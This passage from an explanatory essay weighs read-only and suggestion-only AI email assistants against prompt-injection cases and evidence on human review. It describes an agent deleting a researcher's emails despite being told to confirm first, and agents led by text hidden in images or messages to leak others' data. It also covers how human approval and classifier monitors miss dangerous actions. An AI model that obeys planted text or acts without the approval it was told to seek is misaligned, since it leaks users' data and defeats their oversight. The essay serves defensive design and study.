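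Other connectors have had similar faults. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, the security tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only limits of 14 database connectors in July 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, fixed a flaw in its own connector and recommended connecting it through a database account that has only the permissions it needs. The database then rejects forbidden commands however they reach it. A draft-only Gmail connector has the same weakness as these database connectors if its token still permits sending.

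A read-only limit can be very useful when the database itself enforces it. Willison (2025) discussed a leak involving Supabase, a database service, in which an agent passed private data to an attacker by writing it into the database. Read-only access would have blocked that write. Willison still saw an enormous risk in giving an agent read-only access to such a database, because the agent could read private data alongside an attacker's text.

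Another TrendAI demonstration shows why it matters how much an assistant can read. A simulated bank used an AI agent to extract details from customers' passports, save them and show them to each customer for confirmation. Customers could see only their own records, but the agent could read everyone's. Text hidden in a passport image made the agent copy other people's details into the attacker's record, which the bank then showed to the attacker. TrendAI tried 200 versions of the text on 13 models, and most of the major companies whose models it tested had at least one that leaked some or all of the data.

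That agent could write to the database, but removing this ability wouldn't have been enough to prevent the leak. If the software had simply shown the customer whatever the agent extracted, the other records would still have been exposed, because the customer was the attacker. The caterer could also expose data to the wrong reader by letting a part-time employee use her inbox assistant. If the employee asked about next week's shifts, the assistant's summary might mention a colleague's pay. This could happen without an attacker, a link or an email to anyone outside the business.

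### An inbox that read-only access would have saved

Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. Early in 2026, it deleted her emails without her approval, Engadget reported. No planted text was involved.

Unlike in the Gemini demonstration, the harm in her case came entirely from deleting the emails, so read-only access enforced by the mail provider would have prevented it, even if the model had misinterpreted or lost her instructions. At worst, OpenClaw could have suggested deleting the emails, and she could have said no.

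### What a strict design would have prevented

Coffeefirst and float4 both had in mind an assistant that can't act. The table compares that with the stricter arrangement from the section on write access, in which the mail provider or a secure proxy enforces the limits, suggestions appear as plain text, and the assistant can't open web pages or load images after reading private data. Each verdict is for the reported case with those rules in force and everything else unchanged.

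| Case | If the assistant merely couldn't send or change anything | With the strict design |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Not prevented; the answer itself loaded an image | Prevented |
| Superhuman's summaries | Not prevented, for the same reason | Prevented |
| Salesforce's assistant | Not prevented, for the same reason | Prevented |
| Notion AI's document edits | Prevented only if previews don't load images | Prevented |
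| Notion's email drafts | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Copilot Cowork | Prevented, unless its suggestions load images too | Prevented |
| Claude's page visits | Not prevented; it only opened pages | Prevented |
| Gemini's false warning | Not prevented | Not prevented; the warning was plain text |
| Promotional notes in memory | Prevented only if "anything" includes its memory | Prevented only if outside text can't change its memory |
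| PostgreSQL support desk | Prevented, if the database enforces the limit and a person posts the replies | Prevented, if that person notices any tokens or keys in the replies |
| Passport checks | Not prevented if the customer sees the output | Not prevented, unless the agent can read only that customer's record |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Prevented | Prevented |

Removing the ability to act clearly prevents only the last case, though it also prevents several others under conditions that a developer could easily miss. The strict design does much better against leaks, mainly because plain text excludes the images that carried data out in six cases. It does not prevent Gemini's false warning and offers little protection when the wrong person is reading.

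"Prevented" applies only to the route the researchers used. An attacker facing the strict design could still try to hide information in the wording of a draft, or persuade the caterer to disclose it herself.

### How often such things happen

The cases can't show how common these harms are, because researchers chose the products and published the attacks that worked, while people rarely report uneventful use. Willison's 45 posts on data theft can't show this either, because he chose interesting examples, and they cover coding tools and web browsers as well as email.

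For an attack through planted text, the chance of harm from a given message is roughly

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(followed, if planted) × P(damage, if followed).

The first term is the chance that the message contains planted text. The second is the chance that the model follows it, which the attack rates in system cards roughly measure. The third depends on the product and its user. Researchers demonstrating a flaw plant the text themselves, which makes the first term 1, and look for a product in which the third is high.

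Five successes in five trials don't show how often messages contain planted text. If such text gets through as reliably as it did in Copilot Cowork, the last two terms are both close to 1. The caterer would then have a serious problem within a week if one message in a hundred contained it, but she would probably never see an attack if only one in ten million did.

Microsoft's count of 50 promotional requests comes closest to measuring the first term, but without the total number of links, we can't tell how common such requests are. The count also covers only promotion, which businesses may attempt openly because they don't think of it as an attack.

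Akamai examined about 300 official connectors and found flaws in those of three widely used projects, or about 1%. This is the rate of software flaws, not of attacks on people, and an automated search will have missed some flaws. A single flaw can also matter a great deal if thousands of businesses use the same connector.

Many of these reports come from companies, including Aim, PromptArmor and TrendAI, that sell protection against the attacks they describe and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Their basic findings still seem reliable, since Microsoft patched EchoLeak, Notion confirmed its flaw and Docker withdrew the connector.

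Selection can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Google says it has no evidence that the Gemini attack has been used on real users, which is somewhat reassuring, but a victim who called the number might never connect the call with a summary. Data leaks are even harder to notice. The employee in the EchoLeak demonstration would have seen an ordinary answer to her question and had nothing to report.

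## What people do with suggestions: experiments and usage records

No technical limit on a suggestion-only assistant stops a wrong price in a draft, so the user has to catch it. float4's claim of "0% of the risk" is therefore true only if people who review suggestions catch the bad ones. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do, mostly in medicine and programming. The results are discouraging, though few of the experiments resemble a caterer reading her own mail.

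### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, which the caterer's inbox can illustrate:

1. Gathering information: fetching the client's message, and perhaps the March quote.
2. Analysing it: working out that the client wants to move a tasting and is asking about a price.
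3. Choosing what to do: writing a reply that agrees to Friday.
4. Carrying out the choice: sending the reply.

A suggestion-only assistant gathers information, analyses it and chooses a reply, leaving the caterer only to send it. An assistant that only summarised her mail would stop after the analysis. Designers can also automate each stage to different degrees. At the choosing stage, for example, an assistant could offer three replies, recommend one, or go ahead with one unless she objects.

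A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. As long as the automation worked, people did better with more of it. The average rank correlation was +0.51, where +1 means that more automation always went with better performance. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who were used to more automation did worse (−0.34).

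Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also helped to choose an action. The correlations in these six were much stronger, at +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. So people seem to lose most when a machine starts choosing for them. The Hacker News commenters put the boundary one stage later, between choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant that drafts replies is already past the point where the most trouble appeared in the experiments.

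Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on very few experiments, and most participants were students. A breakdown is also different from bad advice. The caterer would face a breakdown if her assistant went offline in a busy week and she had to answer clients whose earlier messages she had never read.

The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor "situation awareness", or grasp of what is going on. The correlation between automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. An inbox is simpler than the settings they had in mind, but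 their objection is a good reason to look at experiments that test bad advice directly.

### Radiologists and doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. There was no such system, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were right. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

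| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, and correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column.

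*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. One reason for caution is that 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a high error rate for a product in regular use. It's unclear whether this makes the experiment overstate or understate the bias in practice. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case rarer ones would be even harder to catch. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within half an hour.

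A machine can also mislead by failing to point something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study in which the AI sometimes wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. In those cases, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked less at the cancers. For the caterer, the equivalent is a message that her assistant marks as needing no reply. She can't judge that suggestion without opening the message, which the mark is meant to spare her.

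Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make it more persuasive than a number on a scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds this plausible but identified no study that had tested it directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tests wrong advice from a language model. The model listened to simulated consultations and proposed diagnoses while the physicians were still asking questions. The physicians could see the proposals in some consultations, and the software hid them in others.

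When the model was wrong and physicians could see its diagnosis, they reached the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%). When the model was wrong and its diagnosis was hidden, they still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). The hidden cases are a useful baseline because they indicate that the model can't be blamed for all 29 errors. Many of the cases evidently misled both physicians and the model.

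The difference of 16.5 percentage points is not statistically significant (P = 0.09). If we treat each case as independent, the data are consistent with anything from slightly fewer errors after seeing the wrong diagnosis to an increase of about 36 points. The study is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias than the mammography experiment, but its advice came from a real language model during a realistic task.

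People's reported trust in a suggestion is a poor guide to whether they accept it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that clinicians reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that they may have done so because a recommendation looked plausible, saved effort or was hard to check. The caterer might likewise vaguely suspect that £40 a head is too low, but send the quote anyway because looking it up would take five minutes.

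### When a suggestion changes what people believe

A reviewer is a useful check only if she can form her own view. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians decided how many doses of an effective drug to give to a series of patients and then judged how well it worked. An AI system had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to the drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, and they judged the drug more effective for them.

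The researchers expected the effect to be stronger among physicians who thought the AI was reliable or had a positive attitude to AI, but they found no such difference. Sceptical users may therefore be less protected from the effect than they think.

The wrong classification changed what the physicians did, which in turn shaped the evidence they had to learn from. Similarly, if the caterer loses clients because she put off answering enquiries marked as unlikely to book, her records will make the assistant's predictions look correct. Reading each new suggestion carefully won't correct this, because she will be judging it by experience that earlier suggestions shaped.

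### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting suggestions they should have accepted. The nurse-dominant pilot contrasts its results with those of a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied on the AI very little overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that also had 223 participants and may be the same one. In that study, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely by the study's measure, while incorrect support lowered accuracy well below the participants' unaided level.

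People who are reluctant to use a good model's advice can miss out on its benefits. The diagnostic copilot study cites an earlier randomised experiment in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The physicians would presumably have scored higher if they had copied its answers.

When users ignore good advice from a suggestion-only assistant, the assistant mostly becomes less useful rather than less safe. A caterer who rejects a good draft, for example, just writes her own. Ignoring advice becomes a safety problem when the advice is a warning. If the caterer has dismissed the assistant's last thirty flags because they were false alarms, and it then flags a supplier's new bank details as suspicious, she may well dismiss that flag too and pay the wrong account.

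### Approval records from Claude Code

Records from products in daily use cover much longer periods than experiments, which put people in unusual situations for an hour or two. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. Unlike the caterer's assistant, it can act, but until August 2026 its default was to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. A person accepts or rejects each request, much like a suggestion in a queue.

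In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes reported that users accepted 93% of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The rise may not mean that users became less careful, because the software and the people using it had changed in the meantime.

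Many users have reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off entirely.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, letting Claude proceed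 and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible for programming, where a user can watch the work and usually undo a bad change. It applies poorly to email, because a suggestion-only assistant has no work in progress to interrupt. If the caterer stops reading drafts before she accepts them, she has no later chance to step in. She also can't unsend an email, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending one to a customer.

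Code review has a similar pattern. According to the same blog post that cites Mackworth, *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study, examined more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. If the code also improved, that would explain part of the change, since good code needs fewer comments.

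If the caterer's AI assistant needs her approval before acting, she can turn that step off, as many programmers did. She can't do this if the assistant has read-only access, but she can still copy every suggestion into an email without reading it.

### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate of 97% sounds careless, but most requests in Claude Code are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Consider two people who each review 1,000 suggestions, of which 30 are bad:

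| | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 970 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Useless reviewer | 940 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |

We need to know which suggestions were bad to work out what share of them a person caught. But the approval rate does limit how high that share could be. If someone rejects 3% of suggestions and 10% are bad, she caught at most 30% of the bad ones.

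Anthropic got around the problem by planting the bad proposals itself. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

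The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Two features of the study probably affected these rates. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly. Still, the vendor recorded a yes or no for each tester, which leaves little room to interpret the results in Anthropic's favor.

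The result may understate how well the caterer would do, because a computer command is harder to judge at a glance than a letter to a client she has known for years. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before a long task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A drafted reply is more like a plan, which is written in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

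A vendor could use Anthropic's method to measure the caterer's catch rate. Twice a week, the software could add a draft with a known mistake, such as the wrong year, to her queue and stop it from going out if she accepted it. After 30 weeks and 60 tests, a measured rate of 60% would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points. That estimate is rough, but the acceptance figures vendors already collect don't measure catch rate at all.

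### 200 suggestions a week

Suppose the caterer's assistant makes 200 suggestions a week, 1% of them would do harm if she accepted them, and she catches 60% of those. With N suggestions, a harmful share h and a catch rate c, the number of harmful suggestions she accepts each week is

N × h × (1 − c) = 200 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.8.

That is about 42 a year. Most would be minor, such as a wrong delivery time that a client queries, but the calculation treats them all alike. If they arrive independently, she will accept at least one in about 55% of weeks:

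1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.40)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The 1% and the 60% are invented. The table keeps the 1% and replaces the 60% with rates from the experiments, which come from quite different tasks.

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Accepted per week | Accepted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Invented: a very careful reviewer | 0.10 | 5 |
| 60% | Invented: the example above | 0.80 | 42 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 1.09 | 57 |
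| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists | 1.60 | 83 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 1.73 | 90 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 1.90 | 99 |

The radiologists' rates are the shares of X-rays they rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion. Their true catch rates may be somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then make a different mistake.

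Without review, the caterer would accept two harmful suggestions a week. At a catch rate of 13.6%, she would stop only about one in seven of them, so her assistant would be nearly as risky in this respect as one that sends its own replies. To accept fewer than one a year by reviewing alone, she would have to catch more than 99%. Reducing the number of harmful suggestions is easier, and halving it has the same effect as raising her catch rate from 60% to 80%.

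But the two numbers aren't independent of each other. A better model will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first, and the ones that remain will be harder to spot. The caterer will also have less practice at finding them. Suppose a new model cuts the harmful share from 1% to 0.2%, and her catch rate falls from 60% to 15%. She would then accept

200 × 0.002 × 0.85 = 0.34

harmful suggestions a week instead of 0.8. She is still better off, but the number has fallen by a little over half, although the model makes only a fifth as many harmful suggestions. Tuning the model on acceptance could lower her catch rate further.

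An average catch rate also doesn't show differences between kinds of harm. A caterer who catches every misaddressed draft but only 20% of wrong prices has a catch rate of 60% if the two errors are equally common. An attacker who knew this would plant wrong prices. Attacks can also arrive together, since an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it.

### Changes to review and what they cost

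The largest improvement in these tests came from Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a separate model, called a classifier, decides whether to approve each action. It tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Given the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

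Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's added very little in this experiment. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, compared with about 15% of those that the classifier also caught. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people don't reliably notice what the classifier misses.

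Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

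Emails would be harder to classify than commands in some ways. A command to delete a database looks dangerous by itself, but "Yes, £40 still holds" looks wrong only to someone who has read the price list. The classifier would need access to the same records as the assistant, and text planted in those records might mislead both.

False alarms are part of the price. Before the August study, Anthropic tested a quick version of the classifier that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real harmful ones. Adding a slower second look cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If those rates applied to the caterer's 198 harmless and two harmful suggestions a week, the choice would look like this:

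| | False alarms per week | Harmful suggestions missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 16.8 | 0.13 |
| Quick check and second look | 0.8 | 0.34 |

At two minutes per false alarm, the quick check would take about half an hour more of her time each week and stop about 11 more harmful suggestions a year. This assumes she takes every alarm seriously, and people who get 17 false alarms a week may not.

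Human review takes much more time than that. If she spends one minute on each of 200 suggestions, she spends three hours and 20 minutes a week. At a catch rate of 60%, that is nearly three hours for each harmful suggestion she stops. At 13.6%, it is more than 12 hours. (She also improves some of the good drafts while she reads them, so the time isn't all spent on safety.)

The caterer could easily review suggestions in shorter sittings. At 40 suggestions a day, she would stay below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst, as long as she didn't let two days' worth pile up. The gain would be modest, since the testers caught only 17% even at the start. Fatigue may also be only part of the reason for the difference, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the others.

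The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge suggestions, although the FDA's exemption for medical software depends on letting the doctor review the basis for a recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The format may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with physicians reading radiology cases, neither a language model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy significantly.

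DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a different kind of help, designed by researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences. Physicians first learn how accurate the model usually is, and then see a colour for each case showing how far to trust its answer. This signal can direct attention to the right suggestions only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A planted instruction could make the model confident in a wrong answer, and the caterer would then see a green signal beside the draft she most needed to read.

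People also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to the same review of medical education. This suggests making suggestions easier to check rather than more persuasive. Ordinary code could copy the relevant sentence from the original message containing the March quote and show it next to any price in a draft, so that the model can't reword it. The caterer could compare the two figures in a few seconds, and a draft that cited no source for its price would stand out.
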